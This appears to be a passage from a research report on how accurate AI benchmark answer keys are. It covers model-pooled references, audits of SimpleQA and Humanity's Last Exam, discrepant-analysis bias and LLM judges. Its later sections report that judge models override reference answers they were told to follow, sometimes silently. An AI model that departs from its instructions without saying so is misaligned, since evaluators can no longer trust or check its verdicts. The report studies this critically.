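Some test-makers pool several models' answers and filter them instead of taking a vote. FactRBench, a test from the University of Michigan, measures how much of the relevant information a long answer covers. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two ways they collected its reference facts. For 649 questions from real chatbot conversations, they had no existing answers to use, so they had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B answer each question and ran the answers through a claim checker that uses Google results. Every claim the checker confirmed became a reference fact. For another 447 questions, from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics, they took the facts from popular answers written by people.

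The filter improves on a raw model-written key because it brings in evidence from outside the four models. It should remove many invented claims and so raise *r*. But it can't add claims, so if all four models left out an important fact, the key lacks it too, and a candidate that includes it gets no credit for covering it. The filter also favours facts that are easy to find with a search engine, which are probably the ones that most models get right.

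Coverage scores may therefore partly measure resemblance to the four contributors. Liu and colleagues put an asterisk on the contributors' scores to warn that they may be inflated. FactRBench also has a key based on human writing, so we can look for signs of inflation. The table gives each model's coverage and its rank among the 12 models tested.

| Model | Key pooled from models | Key from people's answers |
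|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (contributor) | 77.1% (1st) | 16.5% (5th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (contributor) | 70.7% (2nd) | 17.5% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (contributor) | 69.4% (3rd) | 15.9% (7th) |
| Llama 3.1 405B (contributor) | 68.4% (4th) | 13.8% (9th) |
| Mistral 123B | 67.3% (5th) | 16.6% (4th) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.1% (6th) | 16.3% (6th) |

The four models that contributed to the pooled key take the first four places on it, and three of them rank lower on the human key. Llama 3.1 405B scores a point higher than Mistral 123B on the pooled key but almost three points lower on the human key. This pattern is consistent with inflated scores but doesn't prove inflation, because the two sets contain different questions, and scores on the Reddit questions are so close that small differences change the ranks. The contributors are also large models, which may be more accurate on the topics in the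 pooled set.

All 12 models covered far less of the human key than of the pooled key. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety in what people write. If they are right, the pooled key inflates every model's score, even for models that did not contribute to it, because it consists mostly of points that models tend to mention.

An evaluator could reduce the contributors' advantage without new data by scoring each one only against facts that at least one of the other three also supplied. This would remove the direct advantage of having written part of the answer key, but not the advantage of resembling the other contributors.

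### ERI's four arguments against circularity

The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* gives the most detailed defence of using reference answers written by a model. GPT-5 Mini wrote its 57,750 reference answers. Three judges compared more than 5,000 answers from each tested model with these references and scored them from 1 to 5. GPT-5 averaged 4.48, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 4.30. The smallest models scored much lower, with Llama 3.1 8B the lowest at 2.96. The paper makes four arguments for trusting these results without human checking.

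It first notes that the test is meant to compare models, not to measure their absolute accuracy, and argues that errors in the key cannot distort the ranking because they affect every model equally. In the formula, the key's error rate 1 − *r* is the same for every model, but *q*(1 + *s*) − 1 is not. The argument is sound if all the candidates are equally related to the model that wrote the key, as in the earlier table, where four unrelated models kept their order. It fails if one candidate is more closely related than the others, as GPT-5 probably is.

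On a scale from 1 to 5, a wrong reference can change one answer's score by at most four points. If a share *w* of the references is wrong, each model's average can therefore move by at most 4*w*, and the gap between two models by at most 8*w*. GPT-5's lead of 0.17 over Claude Sonnet 4 could come entirely from reference errors if more than about 2.1% of the references are wrong. For the gap of 1.52 between GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold is 19%. The difference between the large and small models is thus fairly safe, but GPT-5's first place is reliable only if almost all the references are correct.

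The paper's next argument is that the key's author, the candidates and the judges share no training pipeline. This is doubtful for GPT-5, and one of the judges, GPT-4.1 Mini, is also an OpenAI model. For the remaining models, different providers probably do mean lower values of *q* and *s*, but the results of Kim and colleagues and of Gorbett and colleagues show that the values stay well above what independence would give. Using judges from three companies does not change *r*. The judges saw the reference answer, so a judge that follows its instructions will mark answers against that reference even when it is wrong. Averaging three judges reduces marking mistakes and the effect of any preference a judge may have for text like its own, but it does not correct errors in the key.

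All three leading models scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions, and the paper takes this agreement as a sign that those reference answers are right. This is a good argument about random slips. Suppose that when a reference answer is wrong, each model has a 20% chance of also being wrong, and a one-in-three chance of then giving the same wrong answer. If the errors are independent, all three models would match the wrong reference only about three times in 10,000. If GPT-5 Mini misplaced a decimal point in one reference calculation, the leading models' answers would almost certainly expose it.

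The argument is much weaker for errors that the models all learned from the same material. Outdated engineering standards are a likely example, and the paper warns that some of its answers on codes and design may refer to superseded material. All three models could give the old requirement, match the reference answer and score 5. Agreement also doesn't explain the other 31.2% of the questions, where a low score could mean a hard question or a bad reference.

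The paper's last argument is that at most 1.7% of the references are invented, because the leading models scored 3 or less on only 1.7% of the questions. If 1.7% were a true upper limit, GPT-5's first place would be safe, since at least 2.1% of the references would have to be invented to overturn it.

But the 1.7% can include only errors on which the leading models disagree with the reference. In the formula, a share *qs* of the wrong references produces a match and stays hidden, which is 81% when *q* and *s* are both 0.9. If 10% of the references were wrong, the errors would then show up on only 1.9% of the questions, close to what the paper found. The real error rate could also be lower than 1.7%, because the leading models may have failed some of those questions while the reference was right, so the count is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The threshold of 3 may hide further cases,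 since a judge can give a well-explained answer a 4 even if its conclusion differs from the reference.

As further support, the paper reports that small models outscored the leading ones on fewer than 0.1% of the questions. Its reasoning is that small models would repeat a false reference and leading ones would correct it. Kim and colleagues' results suggest the opposite pattern, because accurate models share more of their wrong answers. If GPT-5 Mini made a sophisticated mistake, the leading models would be more likely to repeat it, while the small models would not and would score badly. The paper counts the 26.7% of questions on which the leading models scored above 4 and the small ones below 3 as genuinely difficult. Most of them probably are, but a wrong reference that only good models repeat would produce the same scores.

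The paper proposes that experts check a sample of the references against engineering codes and standards. That would measure *r* directly, which none of the four arguments can do. To find out whether GPT-5's lead is warranted, the experts would also need to record which candidates repeated each error they found.

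## How often are answer keys wrong, and how should they be corrected?

The most direct way to measure an answer key's accuracy is to have people check its entries against evidence. Researchers have done this for two widely used tests, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and their estimates of the share of bad entries range from about 3% to 29%. Much of this range comes from differences in what each team counted as a bad entry and how the test-makers chose their questions.

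### What SimpleQA Verified removed

SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, keeps 1,000 of the original 4,326 questions. Haas and colleagues removed most of the others for reasons unrelated to correctness, so the size of the cut does not show how many questions were faulty.

| Stage | Removed | Left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | – | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 | 54.3 |
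| Drop questions with similar meaning | 224 | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Drop questions with similar wording | 207 | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect web publishers' wishes | 809 | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 637 | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Drop conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 101 | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Drop conflicting sources, numeric answers | 44 | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Replace exact numbers with ranges | 0 | 1,073 | 58.4 |
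| Drop questions that all leading models answer | 73 | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Half of the removals (1,662) were for duplication. For example, SimpleQA had 119 questions on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Another 809 questions were removed because they relied on websites that restrict how AI companies use their pages, and 637 because some kinds of question were too common (nearly a third of the original answers were dates).

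Haas and colleagues removed 145 questions because sources conflicted. These were 4% of all removals but 11.9% of the 1,218 questions that remained when they checked for conflicts, about four times the error rate that OpenAI had estimated for the whole test.

The 11.9% is not an error rate either. Haas and colleagues dropped questions that were ambiguous or whose sources pointed to different answers, even if the reference answer was right. They also corrected some entries and kept them, but they don't report how many. They had favoured questions that models had failed at earlier stages, which probably raised the share of wrong reference answers among the remaining questions.

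To find the conflicts, they checked answers from several models that could search the web against the pages that SimpleQA's human writers had cited. For numeric answers, another model ran code to check whether every source came within 5% of the reference answer. That margin can be wider than the one used for marking. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and the accepted range is 8,199 to 8,365. A source that gave 8,600 would pass the conflict check, even though a model would be marked wrong for the same answer.

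Some marking ranges are also generous. One question asks for "the exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but the key now accepts anything within about 105,000, or 5%, of the recorded 2,111,578. Most ranges are tighter. Of roughly 200 numeric answers Haas and colleagues classified, 44% need an exact match, 42% allow about 1% either way, and 6% allow about 5%.

Models with search tools score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, partly because Haas and colleagues had already dropped or corrected questions on which such models' answers contradicted the answer key. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that the remaining entries are right.

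### How the removals change what the test measures

Removing the disputed questions leaves only facts on which the web sources roughly agree. These are easier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 56.5 over the two conflict stages. Some of that gain came from removing wrong entries, and some probably from removing obscure facts that sources record carelessly. A high score on the cleaned test therefore doesn't show how well a model handles questions on which the sources disagree.

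The preference for failed questions also affects the scores. At five stages, Haas and colleagues favoured questions that were hard for leading models. When several questions shared a source page, for example, they kept one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, if there was one. This puts those three models at a disadvantage, because the filter keeps questions they failed by chance on that attempt as well as questions they lacked the knowledge to answer.

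Models related to the filter models may share some of the disadvantage. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dropped by 4.0 and 4.4 points, while OpenAI's o4-mini rose by 2.9. Claude Opus 4 narrowly led DeepSeek R1 on the original test, 32.3 to 31.9, but trails it on the new one, 28.3 to 33.3.

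The filter can't fully explain the score changes, because Gemini 2.5 Pro gained half a point even though the filter used an older Gemini model. The new mix of topics could also have affected the scores.

The last stage removed 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, to leave more room for improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.4 to 55.6, almost exactly as expected from removing 73 correct answers. Correcting the key had raised the score by several points and removing the easy questions lowered it by several, so it ended close to the original 55.1.

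### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Selecting questions because models fail them matters much more for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that contributors first put each question to several leading models. The question went on to human reviewers only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts reached human review.

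The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields and worked in two rounds. They did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, as it often would for questions that the best models of the day had failed to answer.

As with SimpleQA, a wrong reference answer helps a question through such a filter. Suppose that 5% of the attempted questions had a wrong reference answer, and that the models "failed" 95% of those. Since about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed, the share of wrong answers among the questions that reached the reviewers would be

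0.05 × 0.95 / (13,000 / 70,000) ≈ 26%.

The 5% is invented, but the calculation shows how a modest error rate among contributors can become a high one among the questions that are kept. The prizes may have raised the error rate further, since a contributor could qualify for one with either a hard question or a mistaken one.

Phan and colleagues also had students from leading US universities solve samples of the questions in full, and ran a public bug bounty after the release. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public set.

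### The dispute over chemistry and biology

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research nonprofit that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published a much higher figure, reporting that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that directly conflicted with evidence in peer-reviewed papers. FutureHouse used both human experts and its own AI tools, and released a smaller vetted set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

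In one of FutureHouse's examples, the question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only about five atoms of it. Chemists predict that it would be a solid, and some doubt that it would behave like a noble gas. Published tables of the noble gases on Earth do not include it.

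Another question is how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampule after opening it in a sterile environment. The key gives one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the US pharmacy standard as applying the one-hour limit to single-dose vials and requiring pharmacists to use ampules immediately. FutureHouse traced the likely source of the mistake to a slide from a California pharmacy meeting, which often leads AI research agents to the same wrong answer. An auditor who used such an agent to check this entry would probably have missed the mistake.

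Phan and colleagues responded with a new review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They add that the figure would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method.

| Estimate | Questions covered | What counts as a bad entry | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Whole public set | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
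| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree, and one dissenter is not enough | About 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | The answer directly conflicts with published evidence | 29% ± 3.7 |

The number of objections required to flag an answer makes a large difference. If three experts independently review a sound question and each has a 10% chance of objecting by mistake, at least one will object 27% of the time, but two or more will object only 3% of the time. Requiring two objections therefore prevents many false alarms, but misses more real errors. If the reference answer is wrong and each expert has a 50% chance of noticing, at least one will notice 87.5% of the time, but two or more will notice only 50% of the time.

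So 18% may be too low and 25% too high, and counting dissenters can't settle the question. It's better to look at the evidence a dissenter cites. FutureHouse's criterion has the advantage of requiring published evidence, but papers contradict each other, so a paper that conflicts with an answer doesn't prove the answer wrong. Both sides also have a stake in the result, since the organisers were defending their own test and FutureHouse builds the kind of AI tool it used in its audit.

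Even at the lowest estimate, if the experts are right that 15.4% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect model would score only about 85% on the whole test. A model that scored 95% would have to be repeating some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because it was trained on the answers.

### What HLE-Verified changed

In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, published the largest audit of HLE, *HLE-Verified*. They reviewed all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately, and several models tried each question eight times. Alibaba's own specialists then passed 668 questions without changes.

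In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for questions that seemed fixable, and the specialists chose between the repairs or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain "uncertain", each with a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who might resolve it.

Fewer than 1,143 answers were shown to be wrong, because many of the revisions only repaired the written solution, which graders don't use. In computer science, nearly all the faults in question wording were formatting errors that affected the meaning. The uncertain questions are not known to be wrong, and are especially common in engineering and the humanities, where the auditors often could not decide.

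The published scores allow a better estimate of the share of questions that were changed. Zhai and colleagues scored seven models before and after the corrections, both on all the text-only questions and on the subset in which they had changed the question or the answer. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 points on the subset. If its performance on the other questions stayed the same, the subset must be about 26% of the total. The scores of the other models in the table below give the same share, and one can use it to calculate each model's score on the unchanged questions.

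| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected | Unchanged questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

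The corrections left the order of these models unchanged but changed the gaps between them. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9, while GPT-5.2's lead over Grok grew from about 13 points to 14. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

In the last two columns, Grok answered only about 24% of the unchanged questions correctly, but 43% of the corrected ones. The way HLE selected questions would explain this, since it kept the ones models got wrong. The sound questions got in because models couldn't answer them, but many faulty ones got in because the recorded answer was wrong, and those needn't be hard.

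Another possible explanation is that the corrected answers lean towards what models tend to answer, because models also proposed repairs. The unchanged questions probably include the uncertain ones too, and wrong entries among those would lower the scores in the last column. All three effects could be present, and the scores don't show how much each one contributes.

Some of the corrections are debatable. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. One question was what share of the draft is accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips do the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who had run the experiment could defend the original answer. The question needs to specify exact arithmetic.

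### Why a model's flag is only a lead

Zhai and colleagues used the models' attempts only to flag questions for review. If every strong model failed a question, they might send it back to experts, but they did not treat agreement between all the models and the key as proof that the key was correct. After they repaired questions with faulty wording, the models' average stated confidence on them rose by 2 to 11 percentage points, so unusually low confidence may also point to a badly worded question.

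In earlier audits, many such leads did not turn up an error. Of the 344 items that people reviewed for *Verifying the Verifiers*, only about a third had wrong labels. The models' objections were mistaken on 68, and the rest were ambiguous. For SimpleQA, where a person disagreed with the key, neither the question nor the key was at fault in half of the 56 mismatches.

An auditor who changed the key at every flag would therefore introduce many new errors. These would be especially harmful because each would replace a correct answer with a wrong one that models tend to accept. Whoever follows up a flag has to check the evidence, as they would when first writing the entry.

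### The bias from rechecking only disagreements

To save time, auditors often recheck only the questions on which the candidate's answer differs from the key. In the 1990s, medical researchers ran into the problem with this shortcut, which they call discrepant analysis, while evaluating new DNA tests for chlamydia. They had no perfect test to compare the new ones with. When the new test and the older one gave different results for a sample, they ran a further test to decide which was right. When the results matched, they assumed that both were right, although both could have been wrong.

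Hadgu (1996) pointed out in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that rechecking only the disagreements overstates the new test's accuracy, even if the test that settles them is perfect. Correcting an answer key this way has the same effect. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 50 wrong entries in its key, and a candidate's true accuracy is 80%. On those 50 questions, the candidate gives the right answer to 30, repeats the key's mistake on ten and makes a different mistake on ten.

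| Key and candidate | Questions | Marks at first | Marks after rechecking disagreements | Marks after a full recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 770 | 770 | 770 | 770 |
| Key right, candidate wrong | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key wrong, candidate right | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | 1,000 | 78% | 81% | 80% |

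The first score is two points too low. Rechecking the 220 disagreements finds 40 of the 50 wrong entries in the key and adds the 30 marks the candidate should have received. It misses the other ten, where the candidate gave the same wrong answer as the key, so the corrected score is one point too high.

The general result follows from the earlier formula. In the same notation, the score after a perfect recheck of the disagreements is

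*a* + (1 − *r*)*qs*.

The added term is the share of questions on which the candidate repeats the key's mistake. In the example, the score is 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 81%. The term can't be negative, so the remaining bias can only raise the candidate's score. This bias is largest for candidates that share many errors with the key.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives a similar example. A new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A perfect third test, used only on the nine disagreements, shows that the new test was right on eight. If researchers replace the older test's results with the third test's for those nine patients, the apparent agreement rises to 99.5%. But the new test was right on only 212 patients, or 96.4%, because both tests were wrong on seven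 of the patients on whom they agreed.

The guidance adds that settling the disagreements by coin toss would also raise apparent agreement. Rechecking only the disagreements can turn them into agreements but never the reverse, so a higher score afterward is not evidence that the key has improved.

In a later paper, Hadgu recounts and rejects the argument of the method's defenders, who said it usually gave less biased estimates of how often a test correctly clears healthy people than comparison with culture, the older laboratory method. The example above partly supports the defenders, since 81% is closer to the truth than 78%. But someone who has checked only the disagreements can't know how many shared errors are left, so can't tell whether the score has moved closer to the truth or past it. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 review, reports that experts typically advise against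 the method.

This method survives because it saves money and time. *A 30-Min Nucleic Acid Amplification Point-of-Care Test for Genital Chlamydia trachomatis Infection* cites limits on both as the reason for using it. That study settled disputed samples by taking the result that two of three tests agreed on, and one of the three was the new test being evaluated. An evaluator does the same thing by counting the tested model's answer as a vote when settling disputes over an answer key.

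A more careful study, *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, used a third test to check 86 disagreements between a new test for respiratory infections and an older one. The third test agreed with the new one in 55 cases and with the older one in 31. The study reported these figures but did not use them to change any results, because the third test could be wrong too.

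### How to audit a key

An audit has to include some of the agreements. In the example, the auditor could check all 220 disagreements and a random 200 of the 780 agreements. If ten of the 780 had bad entries, the sample would contain two or three of them on average. Each bad entry in the sample represents 3.9 among all the agreements (780/200), so if the auditor finds three, the estimated total is about 12 and the score falls from 81% to 79.8%. Correcting only those three would leave the score at 80.7%. About one sample in twenty would miss all ten, but even then the auditor could be fairly confident that no more than about 1.5% of the agreements are wrong.

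Comparing the answer key with several unrelated candidate models finds more errors than comparing it with one, because a wrong entry is missed only if every model repeats the mistake. The random sample is still needed to find falsehoods that all the models have learned.

The reviewers shouldn't see the candidate's answer or know whether it agreed with the key. Reviewers who see two competing answers will tend to choose one of them, but in the example both are wrong on ten of the disagreements. It is safer to mix the agreements and disagreements in random order, have each reviewer answer from the evidence, and only then compare the result with the key. The evidence should come from sources close to the fact, because another model could share the candidate's errors. The auditor should also decide in advance how many reviewers must object and what they must cite, since in HLE that choice alone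 changed the rate from 18% to 25%.

Every change to an answer key needs a record of the old entry, the new entry, the reason for the change and the passage that supports the new entry. Zhai and colleagues recorded whether they had changed the question, the solution or the answer, and sorted the faults into 19 types. SimpleQA Verified's table of removals doesn't show how many wrong answers its makers corrected, but a similar record would.

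When an answer key changes, every model needs a new score, including those that nobody complained about. The HLE corrections raised DeepSeek V3.2 from 24.9% to 36.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 30.0% to 38.8%, so Claude stayed ahead. Comparing DeepSeek's new score with Claude's old one would wrongly put DeepSeek well ahead. Publishing both sets of scores with a version number for each key prevents such comparisons.

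Removed questions belong in the results too. The FDA advises against discarding unclear test results, and suggests counting them once as positive and once as negative to see how much they matter. An evaluator can do the same by scoring the removed questions as all wrong, then as all right. Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, so the two scores would be 12 percentage points apart, far more than the gap between many of the models on the leaderboard.

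## Can a model do the marking if people supply the answers?

Once people have written and audited an answer key, someone still has to compare the candidates' answers with it. Twenty candidates taking a test of 4,000 questions produce 80,000 answers, more than most evaluators can pay people to read. A model can mark them cheaply, but how well it marks depends on whether it is given the reference answers.

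Suppose a question asks how a lease affects Abigail's accounts for 2023. She leases some telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at once and $9,000 at the end of each year. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 over two years, which gives $10,500 a year. Nine months fall in 2023, so the expense is $7,875, of which she has yet to pay $4,875. A judge with this reference can look for those two figures in the candidate's answer. Without the reference, it has to apply the simple treatment that the accounting standard IFRS 16 allows for low-value items and do the sums itself. A model that would make a mistake as a candidate will probably make the same one as a judge, and then accept any answer that repeats it.

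Matching is easiest when the answer is a name or a date, because the judge only has to allow for different wording. Long answers are harder because the final figure may be right even though one of the steps is wrong, and the judge has to decide whether that matters.

### How much a reference answer helps

The lease question comes from BFF-Bench, a business and finance test that Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) built for *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote its 160 questions and reference answers from scratch, and each pair took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot test whose reference answers for these subjects came from GPT-4. They found that 15 of those 40 reference answers (37.5%) were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning, and they corrected these 15 by hand before continuing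 the study.

Six models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Three people marked each response against the reference and counted it as wrong if it contained any mistake. They reached a clear verdict on 86% of the responses, and Krumdick and colleagues left out the rest. Five of the six models then acted as judges and marked the same responses under three conditions: with no reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. The table gives each judge's agreement with people as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance. The last three columns cover only the questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly.

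| Judge | All: no reference | All: own answer | All: human reference | Missed: no reference | Missed: own answer | Missed: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

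On the questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its verdicts without a human reference were little better than chance. Using its own answer as the reference did not help, because that answer was wrong. With a human reference, its agreement rose to 0.81. These figures are from the April 2026 revision. The 2025 version showed the same pattern, with 0.21, 0.24 and 0.67 for GPT-4o.

The smallest judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, reached 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 with no reference and 0.52 with its own answers as references. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore spend it on good references before paying for a stronger judge.

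The references helped more because they were correct than because people had written them. Krumdick and colleagues tested this by giving the judges several kinds of reference for the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Agreement was 0.69 with the human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed as correct, and 0.46 with no reference. When the researchers edited the human references to make them wrong, agreement fell to 0.21, so a wrong reference was worse than none. A model can therefore draft the references, as long as a person checks them before the judge uses them.

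The study's design favors the judges that had human references, because the human markers had to grade as if the reference were correct, even if they noticed an error in it. A judge given the same reference could therefore agree with them on a wrong verdict. The effect is probably small, because the analysts had checked the references repeatedly. But the kappas measure how closely a judge applies a reference in the way people do, and can't show whether the reference is correct.

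The judges are also older models. Current models would answer more of these questions correctly, so they would judge better without help. But evaluators write harder questions for stronger models, and the judge is again likely to be marking answers to questions it can't answer itself.

### What if the judge has learned a different answer?

A reference helps only if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. For example, the correct reference for who won the best goalkeeper award at the 2006 football World Cup is Gianluigi Buffon. A "random swap" replaced him with Joyce John II, an unrelated name from the same set of questions. A "plausible swap" replaced him with Jens Lehmann, a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. The researchers kept a plausible answer only if none of the 13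 judges thought it correct.

They did this for about 3,450 questions from four existing tests. For each question, they also prepared two answers, one that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the swapped one. The judges then marked both answers against both references, using SimpleQA's grading instructions. If the reference is "Lehmann", a judge that follows it accepts "Lehmann" and rejects "Buffon".

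Many judges rejected answers that plainly matched the swapped reference. The table shows the share of such answers they accepted on two of the tests, NQ-Open (general knowledge) and SciQ (school science). A correct judge would score 100% in every cell.

| Judge | Random swap, general | Random swap, science | Plausible swap, general | Plausible swap, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 14.0% | 71.2% | 60.5% |
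| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 32.1% | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 30.3% | 98.4% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50.6% | 14.7% | 96.0% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 98.2% | 94.4% | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

With the original references, GPT-4o accepted about 95% of the matching answers to the general questions, so it could do the task. Judges also made the opposite mistake, accepting answers that contradicted the reference but agreed with what they had learned. GPT-4o did this on 8.3% of the general questions with random swaps, and Qwen 2.5 72B did it on 76.9% of the science questions.

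To find the cause of the lost accuracy, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the reference. The loss almost disappeared. The judges could follow a false reference when it matched their own answer, so the problem was references that conflicted with what they had learned. The loss was greater when the swapped name was famous. It was also greater for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, perhaps because a model has seen the permanent facts far more often in training.

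Better instructions helped only partly. On random swaps in the general questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 37.3 percentage points lower with swapped references than with the originals. Explicitly telling the judge to ignore outside knowledge cut the loss to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss on science questions from 48.7 points to 66.2. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the candidate's answer were the actor Bing Russell. The judge reasoned that the correct answer was Shere Khan and marked the candidate wrong.

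For newer model judges, Lee and colleagues' results don't support their claim that this is a fundamental limitation. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 accepted nearly all the matching answers. They were worse at rejecting the original answer when it contradicted the reference. On random swaps in the science questions, GPT-5 wrongly accepted 8.2% of these answers and the reasoning Qwen3 accepted 25.4%.

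Real answer keys contain few references as absurd as Bing Russell, but some of their correct entries will contradict what a judge model has learned. For example, AI research agents often answer "one hour" to the question about the opened ampule in Humanity's Last Exam. If an auditor accepts FutureHouse's reading and corrects the key to "immediately", a judge that has learned the one-hour limit can't tell the correction from one of Lee and colleagues' plausible swaps, and may reject the correct answer. Across the four tests, GPT-4o rejected between 20% and 40% of the answers that matched a plausible swap, and GPT-5 rejected at most 0.4%.

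How much a score drops depends on how many references are surprising. If 5% of the questions have surprising references and the judge rejects 30% of the right answers to those questions, a perfect candidate loses 1.5 points. On a test of common misconceptions, where nearly every reference contradicts what many people believe, it could lose almost 30. A candidate that shares the judge's misconceptions loses nothing, because it got those questions wrong anyway, and the judge may accept some of its wrong answers. The judge can therefore bring back the bias towards related models that an independent key was meant to prevent.

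Sometimes a judge departs from the reference for a good reason. When Krumdick and colleagues supplied deliberately wrong references, a judge recognised the error in a few cases and accepted a right answer. Most of the unexpected acceptances were mistakes, such as claiming that the answer matched the reference when it did not. An evaluator can still use the judge to catch wrong references by asking for a verdict based only on the reference, and a separate note if the reference looks wrong. A person can then check those references against the evidence. If the judge overrules a reference without reporting it, nobody can tell which answers it marked against the reference and which it marked on its own judgement.

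### Do judges agree with human markers?

Recent comparisons with people have found some model judges too strict and others too lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collects 876 questions that members of the public put to South Korea's National Fire Agency, and uses the officers' replies as reference answers. One person asked whether an open-air corridor counts towards a floor's area when deciding if the floor is legally "windowless", a status that can require sprinklers. The answer depends on a definition in a different law. The model judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers but tended to be too strict.

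A model judge was too lenient in *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of an assistant that answers students' questions about postponing exams. A team at MacEwan University in Canada wrote 43 questions with reference answers. Three people and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each scored the assistant's replies from 0 to 2 for correctness. The people gave an average of 1.24 and GPT-5.4 gave 1.44. Their scores matched on only 18 of the 43 replies. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.144 between GPT-5.4 and the people, compared with an average of 0.60 between pairs of human markers.

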